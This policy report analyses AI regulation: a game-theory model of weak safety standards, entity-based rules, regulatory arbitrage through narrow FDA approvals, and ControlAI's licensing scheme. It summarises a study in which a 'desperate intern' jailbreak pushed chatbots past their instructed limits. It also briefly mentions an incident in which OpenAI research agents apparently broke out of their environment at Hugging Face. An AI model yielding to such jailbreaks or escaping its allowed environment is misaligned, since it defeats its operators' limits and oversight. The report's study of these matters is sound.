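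That criticism is persuasive against a long list of duties for every general-purpose model, but much less so against a few duties, limited to catastrophic risks, for a handful of firms. Rules on uses can also burden harmless activity. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered seriously until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. The bill defined a decision so broadly that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, or even to ask a language model for help writing the job description.

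### A game between the creator and the specialist

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses game theory, the mathematics of how parties respond to one another's choices, to show that a weak safety standard for application developers alone can make the final product less safe than no standard. This challenges an assumption that both sides could otherwise share, that an inadequate sector rule at least does no harm.

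Their game has a regulator, a general-purpose creator (the model developer) and a domain specialist (the application developer). They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the creator, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to share the revenue.
3. The creator builds the model to some level of performance and safety, or walks away.
4. The specialist improves the model for its own field, or walks away.

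If either company walks away, both earn nothing. Otherwise the product brings in revenue that depends on its final performance and safety. Each company pays for its own improvements and wants the largest profit.

The main result already appears in a simpler version that leaves performance out. Let β₀ be the level of safety that the creator supplies and β₁ the final level after the specialist's work. The specialist can add safety but can't take it away. Revenue is r times β₁, so customers pay more for a safer product. The creator receives a share δ of the revenue, between 0 and 1, and the specialist receives the rest. Costs rise with the square of the improvement, which makes each further step more expensive than the last. The profits are:

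Creator: δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Specialist: (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

The constants c₀ and c₁ measure how expensive safety is for each company. In a numerical example, r, c₀ and c₁ are all 1 and the companies split the revenue evenly, so δ is 0.5.

In the case without regulation, the specialist moves last, and each unit of safety it adds brings it half a unit of revenue. It earns the most by adding 0.25, whatever the creator's safety level. The creator can predict this, and its own best choice is also 0.25. The product therefore has a safety level of 0.5, and each company takes 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and keeps 0.1875.

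Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4, below its current 0.5. The creator can now supply no safety and still count on a product at 0.4, because the law obliges the specialist to make up the difference. The specialist spends 0.16 to do so, receives 0.2 in revenue and keeps 0.04, a small profit but more than the zero it would earn by withdrawing. The creator receives 0.2 and spends nothing, so it earns more than its earlier profit of 0.1875. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the final level falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

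The creator gains from holding back whenever half the required level exceeds 0.1875, which means any standard above 0.375. A lower standard changes nothing, and one between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. A standard of 0.5 or higher can't reduce safety, because the specialist must deliver at least what the companies would have delivered without regulation.

If the regulator applies the same 0.4 to the creator, the result is very different. The creator has to supply 0.4, the specialist still finds it worthwhile to add 0.25, and the product reaches 0.65. These are the outcomes for several standards, with the revenue always split evenly:

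| Standard | Safety from the creator | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.4 for the creator | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.165 | 0.263 |
| 1.0 for the specialist | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the creator, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A strict standard for the specialist alone raises safety to 1.0, but the creator supplies just enough to keep the specialist from walking away and takes all the profit. With standards for both, the product is equally safe, the companies share the work, and each earns more than it did without regulation.

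The companies can't reach that last outcome through a promise alone. They could agree that the creator will supply 0.5 and the specialist will raise the product to 1.0. But once the creator has done its part, the specialist can increase its profit from 0.25 to 0.3125 by adding only 0.25. That would leave the creator with 0.125, less than it earns with no agreement. The creator expects this, so it never invests the 0.5. A legal standard makes the specialist's promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

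These results hold for other numbers too. Laufer and colleagues prove that with costs of this form, and any fixed split that gives both companies some revenue, there is a weak standard for the specialist that lowers safety. They also prove that standards for both companies, set slightly above the levels they would have chosen anyway, make both better off.

The pattern still holds when performance is put back into the game. One of their examples has a single creator and three specialists in different fields. A standard of 1.2 for the specialists lowers safety in two of the three fields and lowers total safety across all three. When the creator also has to meet a standard of 0.8, nothing backfires and the least safe product improves. Laufer and colleagues then solved 49,686 versions of the game with one specialist, varying the standards and the split of revenue. Regulation backfired when the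 specialist's standard was just below the unregulated level of safety and the creator's was low or absent. In further trials that regulated only the specialist, the creator put all its money into performance and left safety to the specialist.

### What the result depends on

The game applies only if the creator can leave safety work to the specialist. If the specialist could add very little safety at a reasonable price, the creator would gain almost nothing by doing less itself. The game therefore fits a problem such as wrong answers in a medical chatbot, which both companies can reduce. It is a poor fit for a tendency to deceive that arises in training and that the specialist can't detect. The argument about catastrophic risks therefore needs other support, but the game does give a reason to set standards for the model even in the fields that sector agencies know best.

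The result also depends on customers being willing to pay for safety. If they weren't, neither company would supply any safety without regulation, and a standard for the specialist could only help. The game includes revenue and cost but leaves out injuries to other people and the lawsuits that might follow, even though the market is most likely to supply too little safety when other people bear the harm.

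How much safety drops depends on how the companies divide the revenue. It falls to 0.4 only because the even split stays fixed, as it might under a standard price list. Laufer and colleagues let the companies bargain after they learn the standard. In their worked example, with a standard of 0.49, the creator ends up with about 88 percent of the revenue and safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49. With a standard of 0.4, two companies seeking the largest joint profit would agree to give the creator about 40 percent of the revenue. The creator would then gain nothing by holding back, so safety would stay at 0.5.

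The game also has only one creator, whereas a real application developer that received an unsafe model could threaten to buy from a competitor. The regulator in the game can measure safety as a single number and always enforces its standard, which no agency can do with a general-purpose model today.

Laufer and colleagues did not test any of this on real companies, so we can't learn from their paper whether any existing sector rule has backfired. It does show that, to find out, a regulator would need to know how safe products were before the standard, and whether model developers cut back on safety work once their customers became responsible for it.

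### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan agree that some dangers arise before a product exists, but they think the model is the wrong thing to regulate. They wrote the paper before Ball joined the White House science office in 2025. Their sample threshold of $1 billion a year includes only spending on models trained on large, varied data and meant to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people or better.

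The dollar figure is only an example. A legislature could count spending on computation alone, or combine spending with the size of a training run. It could also regulate any company that has trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with duties covering all of the company's risky activities. Ball and Ramakrishnan call this last option a sensible intermediate step. SB 53 already limits some of its duties to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, as the law firm ZwillGen notes.

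Their main reason is that companies change more slowly than models. The list of frontier firms stays fairly stable from year to year, and a legislator can follow it without understanding reinforcement learning. A high spending threshold also lets a regulator with few technical staff focus on a few firms.

A rule on companies also avoids the problem of defining when a model counts as new, which any rule on models faces. Developers constantly fine-tune models, combine them and connect them to other software. If every small change required a new disclosure, the rule would be unworkable, but a looser definition could miss an important change. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models. The company would also report major decisions between those dates, whether it described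 them as releasing a model or changing one.

They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug companies because of when the risks arise. A drug rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its manufacturer does after it leaves the factory. A bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe product risky. AI developers are like banks because they keep running and changing their systems after release, and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse those systems.

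Some risks also come from combining models. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, a highly capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons and a weaker model that has it. Each might look acceptable on its own, but the two together could be dangerous. Many small models working together raise a similar problem, because each may fall below a computation threshold that their combined total would exceed.

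The Hugging Face incident, which happened a year after their paper, fits this account well. It involved agents running on two models, and OpenAI's handling of its tests mattered as much as the models did. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the research model exceeded SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. LawAI has since recommended that California attach the reporting duty to the developer, so that it covers incidents involving any of the developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training.

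Entity-based rules also have weaknesses. A developer might divide its research among several subsidiaries so that none spends $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators have long treated related companies as one, for example in banking and labour law, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small group of firms. They say less about how to decide which costs count as AI research. A spending threshold requires rules for this, and developers could exploit loose ones, much as they could exploit loose rules for counting computation.

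Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more about dangerous abilities spreading to firms behind the frontier. If a model that cost far less than $1 billion could help someone make a biological weapon, a rule that covered only the biggest spenders would not apply to its developer. They write that they have no very good answer to this problem. A separate set of rules might work while only a few smaller firms had such models. After that, governments might consider restricting who can possess or use powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such restrictions as a serious threat to personal liberty and doubt they would work without close cooperation between countries. They are more confident that society should invest heavily in protecting critical infrastructure from AI-assisted attacks.

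A spending threshold also does not settle what the covered firms must do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range from periodic disclosure to the constant inspections and operating licences that apply to nuclear power stations, and say they may disagree with each other about where on that range the law should be. Their proposal also does not deal with the companies that turn models into products. A firm that adapts a general-purpose model for hospitals is unlikely to spend close to $1 billion a year on AI research, so its duties would still depend on the use it declares.

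## How could a developer use a narrow approval to avoid regulation?

A company that wants to sell medical software tells the FDA what the software is for, and the agency reviews it for that purpose. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which proposes the application licence, says in a footnote that an "unscrupulous" company could exploit this by developing a dangerous general-purpose model but seeking approval for only "one narrow sector-specific use". This would be a form of regulatory arbitrage, which lawyers have studied mainly in tax and finance.

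### Countries, categories and declared uses

*The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) describes regulatory arbitrage as targeting the gap between a transaction's economic substance and its legal treatment. The term comes from finance, where traders buy something in a cheaper market and sell it in a more expensive one until the two prices meet. Regulatory arbitrage doesn't close the gap, because the law stays the same however many companies exploit it. A company keeps its cost advantage for as long as the rules differ. *The Concept of Regulatory Arbitrage*, a chapter on law and finance, adds that businesses arrange their activities to move between levels of regulation because the levels have different costs and benefits.

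Some companies exploit differences between countries, for example by moving across borders (Oxford Law Blogs, 2019). An AI developer could likewise release a model only where there are no rules on models.

Other companies change a product's technical category, as seed companies did when they altered seeds with chemicals and radiation to stay outside the EU's law on modified crops. Similarly, a model developer could stop a training run just below a FLOP threshold, then give the model more computing time to answer each question.

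ControlAI's footnote is about declared uses, where a company stays in the same country and sells the same technology but describes the technology's purpose in a way that brings lighter rules or none. This is probably the cheapest method, since changing a description costs much less than moving a company or redesigning a model.

### A radiology tool that can do other things

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but less than a third of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which California's SB 53 applies. The model can read chest X-rays and draft the radiologist's report. It can also recommend drug doses, trade shares through a brokerage account and find flaws in software. The developer asks the FDA to authorise a tool for drafting radiology reports and doesn't mention the other abilities.

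Companies are already building tools that draft preliminary findings for a radiologist to review. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to two of them, Cognita Chest X-Ray in March 2026 and Aidoc's First Read in June. There is no sign that either company is hiding anything.

The best guide to what the FDA would examine is its August discussion paper on generative AI devices, although FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, quotes the central point. The agency would evaluate the final product as users will meet it, "and not the foundation model standing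 alone". (A foundation model is another name for a general-purpose model.)

The paper proposes ten areas for testing, and the device's intended use and risk would determine which ones apply. For the radiology tool, they would probably include clinical knowledge, honesty about uncertainty, consistency over repeated runs and performance across groups of patients. In another test, which comes closer to checking for undeclared abilities, testers would try to push the device outside its purpose with adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations. A device would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests.

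The FDA might discover that a user can trick a hospital's radiology tool into recommending a dose or writing code for a cyberattack. The developer could then add filters and get the tool approved. But the underlying model would still have those abilities, and the developer could sell other customers access to it without the filters.

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, may be an exception to the finding that no authorised device runs on a large language model. It shows how tightly a developer can confine such a model. Innolitics describes it as a conversational interface around a fixed protocol. This design can protect UpDoc's patients, but it does not affect anyone who uses the underlying model elsewhere.

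The FDA has suggested that model developers could voluntarily file confidential information about their models, which device makers could cite. Innolitics lists what the agency would want, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care and its safeguards. Nothing on the list concerns trading or hacking. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the FDA acknowledges in its paper that developers have "limited incentive to disclose".

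The developer's four abilities would therefore receive very different treatment:

| Ability | Who would review it before sale? | Who could act afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting reports from X-rays | FDA | FDA |
| Recommending drug doses | FDA, if the developer offers the model for that purpose | FDA and state medical boards |
| Trading shares | No agency reviews the model, though securities rules cover financial firms that use it | Securities regulators |
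| Finding flaws in software | No one | Prosecutors, if someone breaks into a computer |

### What the developer gains

The developer's clearest gain is the money it saves on reviews. It pays for testing on one medical use but still earns money from customers who use the model for other medical purposes. A competitor that declared every medical use would have to pay for evidence on each.

But the developer doesn't need the radiology approval to sell its model as a general assistant, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. No federal statute requires approval before a company sells access to a general-purpose model, so the developer could drop the hospital product and avoid sector review without seeking any approval. Under present law, then, the gap is wider than the footnote suggests. ControlAI's scenario makes most sense in a future system where a model needs some agency's approval before anyone can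 use it, and approval from one agency is enough.

A narrow approval could still help in smaller ways. Customers may take FDA clearance of the radiology tool as a sign that the whole model is safe. The FDA's exception for authorised devices also gives the developer some legal protection that a developer with no authorised device lacks. The developer could know that radiologists ask the tool about drug doses without being held responsible for that use, much as a drug company may know that doctors prescribe its product off-label.

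### How the FDA decides what a product is for

American law defines a medical device partly by its purpose. A program can be a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, so two programs with identical code can have different legal status.

Whether a product falls under FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), the agency's revised guidance on low-risk health products, depends heavily on how its maker words its claims. A maker may claim that its software helps people relax, or that tracking sleep and exercise, as part of a healthy lifestyle, "may help living well with anxiety". If it claims that the product treats an anxiety disorder, the wellness policy no longer applies.

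For products that estimate measurements such as blood pressure, the FDA also considers the advertising, the user interface and what the product does, as well as the label. A product falls outside the policy if any of these includes treatment guidance or a claim of clinical accuracy, or if its maker intends its output to guide medication doses. The developer in the example therefore couldn't describe its dose advice as wellness.

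A disclaimer can still strongly affect how the FDA treats a product. In one FDA example, a company advertises a wearable sensor to elite athletes. The sensor measures electrolyte balance, lactate and haemoglobin, all of which could interest a doctor. The label restricts it to exercise and fitness, and a disclaimer rules out using it to diagnose any condition. The FDA accepts it as a wellness product, provided the company has validated the measurements.

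Developers of general-purpose models use disclaimers too. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) write in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* that most language models come with a statement that they are not for medical advice, and they attribute the absence of FDA regulation to these disclaimers. Penn LDI's *How AI’s Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* concludes that the same tools would probably count as devices if companies marketed them for clinical decisions.

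Adding "talk to your doctor" to a piece of advice may not help a developer much in avoiding regulation. According to Innolitics, the FDA's discussion paper treats advice that directs a patient to act as equally directive with or without that phrase. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes this as a question the agency is still considering. If the FDA adopts that view, a developer will do better to disclaim medical use altogether than to admit it and add warnings.

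### What the decision-support guidance leaves out

To qualify for the Cures Act's exclusion for software that advises clinicians, a program must meet four conditions:

- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating disease.
- It lets the professional check the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

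The FDA revised its interpretation of these conditions on 6 January 2026, then replaced that revision on 29 January with the current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the 6 January text, describes two relevant changes. The FDA will generally not enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It may also decline to enforce them against software that turns a radiologist's findings into a draft report with a diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews the draft and the software doesn't analyse the image. An expert quoted in AuntMinnie's *LLMs in radiology may find opening in updated FDA guidance* says the FDA would have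 regulated this software under the previous guidance.

The developer in the example could therefore avoid FDA review even for its radiology tool by asking the radiologist to type in the findings and having the model write them up, instead of letting the model read the X-ray. If the tool no longer reads images, this is an ordinary response to the rule, because the product does less. It is arbitrage if the model will still read any X-ray that a radiologist uploads and the developer has only stopped advertising this.

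Covington points out that the January revision never addresses AI, although the agency presented it as focused on AI. The revision covers only software for health professionals, so it offers no policy on consumer chatbots or symptom checkers. The Congressional Research Service (2026) found that the wellness guidance doesn't specifically address AI products either.

The exclusion doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients, because it applies only to software for health professionals. Weissman and colleagues note that the FDA has previously said it would consider decision software for patients and carers to be a device. A general chatbot stays outside FDA review because its developer declares no medical purpose, so its status depends on whether that declaration holds up.

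### How often chatbots give device-like advice

Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could keep a general chatbot within the limits for unregulated software. They gave 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 a prompt describing each model as a decision-support tool in a doctor's office that the FDA had not authorised. They also instructed the models to support the professional's judgement without directing it, and to avoid specific diagnoses or treatment instructions, especially in emergencies.

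The researchers wrote scenarios for cardiology, family medicine, immunology, neurology and psychiatry. In each, they first asked for advice on preventive care, then described an emergency: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke or an opioid overdose. Finally, they used what they called the "desperate intern" jailbreak, in which the user claims to be an intern who doesn't know what to do. They ran every scenario five times, which gave 25 answers per model for each kind of request. They then repeated the procedure with a longer prompt that included 48 examples from the FDA's guidance.

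The table gives the share of final answers that resembled the output of a device:

| Request | GPT-4, rules only | GPT-4, rules and examples | Llama-3, rules only | Llama-3, rules and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Llama-3 started to give device-like answers to a few of the preventive questions, then replaced them with a refusal. In emergencies, the examples made no difference to the overall rates. After the intern's plea, GPT-4 gave fewer device-like answers with the examples than without them, while Llama-3 gave about twice as many.

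Some of the advice, such as giving antibiotics through a vein, was suitable only for trained staff. Weissman and colleagues judged every suggestion clinically appropriate, but this is hard to reconcile with their table of results, in which Llama-3 recommends aspirin for a severe allergic reaction and for an opioid overdose.

The study is good evidence that a written instruction didn't reliably confine these two models to a declared use, but weaker evidence of danger. The FDA treats specific advice in an emergency as a device function, so a chatbot that tells a bystander to give naloxone for an overdose counts as a failure, even though bystanders are supposed to do that. The samples were small, and newer models may follow such instructions more reliably. The researchers also compared the answers with guidance that isn't legally binding.

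The study also did not show that OpenAI or Meta was selling an illegal device, because it measured what the models produced, and the law depends mainly on what the seller intends. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need either new technical ways to keep a model to its approved use or a new kind of authorisation for general decision support. They admit that nobody knows the best way to assess the safety of a product with such a broad purpose.

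### Utah's acne pilot

Nolla Health, a New York start-up, has done the opposite and declared a narrow medical purpose. On 5 October 2026 it began a pilot in Utah in which its AI prescribes acne treatments from a list of only eight creams and gels. For the pilot, Utah set aside its law requiring a licensed prescriber, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

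In a Utah pilot, patients photograph their faces and describe their medical history. The software scores the acne, selects a treatment and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. Cybernews' *AI acne prescriptions in Utah start under review* reports that the pilot covers only adults with mild or moderate acne, and excludes oral drugs and patients who are pregnant or have weakened immune systems.

For the first 100 patients, a physician reviews each prescription before it goes out. For the next 400, physicians review the prescriptions weekly, after the AI has issued them. HealthDay reports that a physician will then check at least 10 percent each month. Nolla must tell the state about any adverse event within 24 hours and report how often the reviewing physicians agree with the AI. Nolla says physicians and the AI agreed in more than 96 percent of cases in its internal tests, according to NDTV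 Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*.

Utah has not certified Nolla's technology. The state's Office of AI Policy negotiates agreements that change how an existing rule applies to one product for a limited, supervised period. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the office must work with the agency that regulates the industry. Utah's medical licensing board had earlier protested that nobody consulted it about Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. Nolla met with the board before starting its pilot, and a physician the board chose oversees the reviews.

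A patient in Utah can also describe the same acne to a general chatbot and ask about isotretinoin, a powerful drug that the pilot excludes. No physician reviews a sample of the chatbot's answers for the state, and its developer has no agreed list of treatments. ECRI, a non-profit that studies patient safety, ranked the misuse of AI chatbots first on its list of health technology hazards for 2026. eMarketer's *Watchdog raises concerns over consumer use of health AI chatbots* reports that ECRI noted that products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neither designed nor regulated for health care.

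The chatbot can't send a valid prescription to a pharmacy. This limit protects a patient who wants isotretinoin much better than one who asks whether to double the dose of a medicine already at home. Nolla accepted supervision because it wanted to do something that Utah reserves for licensed clinicians. A company that only gives advice can avoid these conditions by saying less about what its product is for.

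### What sector regulators can still do

Declaring a narrow use may not protect a developer from the FDA, which can look beyond the developer's own account of what its product is for. Martin and Peile (2026) apply this reasoning to ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for health questions, in *AI in Medicine*, written for a Harvard centre on health law. They argue that the service's intended use includes diagnosing symptoms and referring people for care, which would make it an unregulated medical device. If they are right, the FDA could act under its existing powers.

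State authorities have begun to act on medical chatbots. Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine filed a complaint in May 2026, which Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) calls the first action of its kind by a state medical board. The firm also describes state limits on chatbots that offer therapy or use professional titles. In January, families settled five lawsuits alleging that chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides and mental health crises.

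These cases weaken ControlAI's argument where a sector has an active regulator. If the developer in the example began to advertise its radiology tool for drug dosing, the FDA would have a straightforward case against it, because approval for one purpose doesn't cover another. Securities regulators could act against a financial firm that used the model to break their rules. Oxford Law Blogs lists constraints on regulatory arbitrage besides the law, including transaction costs, professional standards, ethics and politics. A well-known AI developer that misled the FDA would also risk its reputation with the hospitals it wanted as customers.

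Enforcement takes time, however. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal policy could be months or years away, and that the FDA's paper leaves open which generative AI functions count as devices. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency has received hundreds of comments to work through. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) adds that the FDA's ideas for monitoring products after release may require new legal powers.

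Waiting for a sector regulator wouldn't address the model's ability to find software flaws, because no agency approves products for that purpose. The developer doesn't need to avoid applying or make a false declaration. The same is true of the model's ability to help with biological weapons. The gap in regulation is therefore widest for dangers that no sector covers, and narrower for the medical and financial uses that sector agencies already oversee.

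### Evasion and gaps that nobody planned

ControlAI's footnote describes deliberate evasion, in which a company knows that its model is dangerous and uses a narrow application to keep regulators from looking further. The footnote names no company that has done this, and there seems to be no publicly documented case. This is only slightly reassuring, because the FDA has authorised at most a handful of products that run on language models, so few developers have had a medical approval they could use this way.

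*New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies* reports that chatbots claiming to give patients medical advice have reached the EU market in a way that is "likely illegal". The companies behind them declared a medical purpose but apparently sold them without the approval that purpose requires. This is closer to lawbreaking than to arbitrage, and a sector regulator can deal with it by enforcing existing law.

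ChatGPT Health is harder to classify. If Martin and Peile are right, OpenAI drew the boundary of its product in the wrong place, but that wouldn't show that it did so to evade the FDA. A developer may disclaim medical use to avoid review or because it doubts that its model is good enough for medicine, and the wording could be the same in both cases.

Most of the gap exists even when a developer honestly sells its model as a general assistant. Penalties for false declarations might deter the company in ControlAI's footnote, but they wouldn't affect an honest developer. An application licence would have to cover that developer too.

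## What is an application licence, and how would it work?

An application licence, as ControlAI proposes it, is a permit that a company would need before building a product on a large general-purpose model. To get one, the company would have to tell a new federal regulator what the product is for and which sectors will use it. ControlAI also proposes licences for training large models and running large data centres. The scheme's wider aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence in general tasks.

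The scheme grew out of *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024), a plan to prevent the development of superintelligence for at least 20 years. Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI, where David Kasten ("davekasten") works on policy. In the plan's first phase, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions, including national regulators to license the largest models.

ControlAI condensed this phase into short briefs for legislators. The American brief is undated, but Kasten sent the White House an almost identical text on 14 March 2025, when the administration was collecting ideas for an AI Action Plan. That text, *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), argues that the United States can safely build "narrow" or "tool" AI for purposes such as cancer research. It describes artificial general intelligence, which could do any intellectual task a human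 can, as a threat to everyone that might be only two to four years away.

The application licence fits awkwardly into the distinction between general-purpose and narrow systems. A regulator can license a general-purpose model only for reading X-rays, but the licence doesn't make the model itself narrow.

### The regulator

ControlAI would give the job to CAISI, which was called the US AI Safety Institute when Kasten wrote to the White House. ControlAI would let CAISI refuse permission and order shutdowns, whereas Obernolte wants it only to support the sector agencies.

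Commissioners would run the new agency, as they do at the Securities and Exchange Commission. The president would nominate them, the Senate would confirm them, and neither party could hold more than half the seats plus one. AI companies could fund the agency through fees, as drug makers partly fund the FDA. A board of experts would set the thresholds for licences and could shut down a dangerous model or application.

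ControlAI prefers an agency outside the Department of Commerce, where CAISI is now, but accepts that Congress might leave it there or move it to Energy or Homeland Security. It advises against housing the agency in the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, because legal limits on their dealings with Americans would make it hard to work with US companies.

### The three licences

A company would need a **training licence** to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. It would have to give the regulator detailed plans for managing the risks of developing and deploying the model, including a procedure for shutting it down.

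Cloud companies and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need a **compute licence**. They would have to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities, as banks do, so that nobody could secretly use their computers for an unlicensed training run.

The **application licence** is for companies that build applications on a licensed model. It would require them to declare the application's purposes and sectors, and it would let the regulator check that a modified model still meets the safety rules, particularly if the change makes it more capable. A new submission would be approved automatically if it was "substantially similar" to an existing licence and did not significantly increase capability. The company would still need any approvals its sector requires, such as the FDA's for a medical device.

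ControlAI writes in its footnote about evasion that this licence "would enable such an approach", meaning regulation by sector. ControlAI therefore offers the licence to Congress as a way to support the sector agencies, not replace them.

### How the thresholds fit together

A site running at exactly the compute threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s would need 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years, to reach the training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The table shows how long other sites would take to reach the training threshold and to train the model in the radiology example, which needs 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

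| Sustained speed | Time to perform 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to perform 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 3.2 years | 9.5 years |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 116 days | 347 days |
| 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 29 days | 87 days |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | 12 days | 35 days |

A site just large enough to need a compute licence is therefore far too slow to train a frontier model by itself. Around a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips can reach 10¹⁷ FLOP/s at full speed, so the licence would also cover organisations with no plans to train a frontier model.

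The low threshold makes more sense if a developer divides a training run among several sites. Forty sites at 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, working together with no loss of efficiency, could reach the training threshold in 29 days. If the compute licence began at 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, none of them would have to check its customers. A developer could still use forty sites that each ran slightly below 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The developer would need a training licence, because that threshold counts all the computation that goes into a model, but no data centre would have to identify the developer.

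ControlAI doesn't specify whether 10¹⁷ FLOP/s is a site's maximum speed or its normal running speed. It also doesn't specify the precision of the arithmetic, and the same chip performs more operations per second on less precise numbers.

### Capabilities that no licence would allow

The regulator would also enforce four prohibitions, which come from *A Narrow Path* and would apply even to models below the thresholds:

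- AI must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks.
- Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system without a robust safety case, which is an argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities.
- AI must not escape its designated environment, or have access to outside systems that the regulator considers unsafe.
- AI should not improve or develop other AI systems.

The American brief accidentally reverses the rule about safety cases. It rules out AI systems "unless a robust safety case cannot be made", which would allow only systems that nobody can show to be safe. The version ControlAI sent to the White House has "can be made".

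The rule against escape closely fits the Hugging Face break-in, but it is less clear whether a prohibition would have prevented it. OpenAI had not intended its agents to escape, so the regulator would have needed to find the weakness before the test began.

The rule against AI improving AI is the most contentious. When *A Narrow Path* appeared online, one reader commented that the rule would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to be useful. A reply on the authors' behalf explained that it covered only "found systems", which come from mathematical optimisation, and exempted software that people write themselves. The reader then asked whether the rule covered ChatGPT, whose weights come from such optimisation. If it does, as the definition suggests, the exemption protects ordinary software but few of the AI systems that people find most useful.

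### A radiology tool under the three licences

As before, the radiology tool developer's model can also trade shares and find flaws in software. Under ControlAI's scheme, the developer would have to deal with the AI regulator long before it approached the FDA.

Suppose the developer rents a data centre that sustains 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for 87 days. The data centre's capacity is forty times the compute threshold, so its owner must have a licence and know who the customer is. The regulator could then check whether the customer has a training licence.

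To get the training licence, the developer submits its plans for managing risk, because there is no model to test yet. ControlAI wants the regulator to make sure that models are safe "before, during, and after development". The regulator could test the model during training, which is its best chance to discover that the model can find flaws in software. ControlAI doesn't specify which tests the regulator should use.

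The developer next applies for an application licence, declaring the purpose as drafting reports from chest X-rays and the sector as health care. If this is the first such tool, the AI regulator has no similar licence to compare it with and must review the application. The developer also needs the FDA's approval, though ControlAI doesn't specify which agency should decide first. A competitor that later builds much the same tool on the same model could expect automatic approval from the AI regulator, but not from the FDA.

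Now a brokerage firm wants to use the unchanged model to trade shares. It has to declare a new purpose and a new sector. The model is no more capable than before, so whether approval is automatic depends on what "substantially similar" means. The trading program would be approved automatically if the regulator compares models, since it uses the same one as the radiology tool, but it would need a review if the regulator compares uses.

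The second reading is more sensible. The choice of reading matters because the application licence would be a trading model's only review before sale, and automatic approval would remove that review.

Finally, the developer fine-tunes the radiology tool on computer code so that it can connect to more hospital systems. The purpose and the sector stay the same, but the model gets much better at finding flaws in software. This fine-tuning might take 10²² FLOP, one three-thousandth of the original training run, so regulators who counted operations would have little warning of the change.

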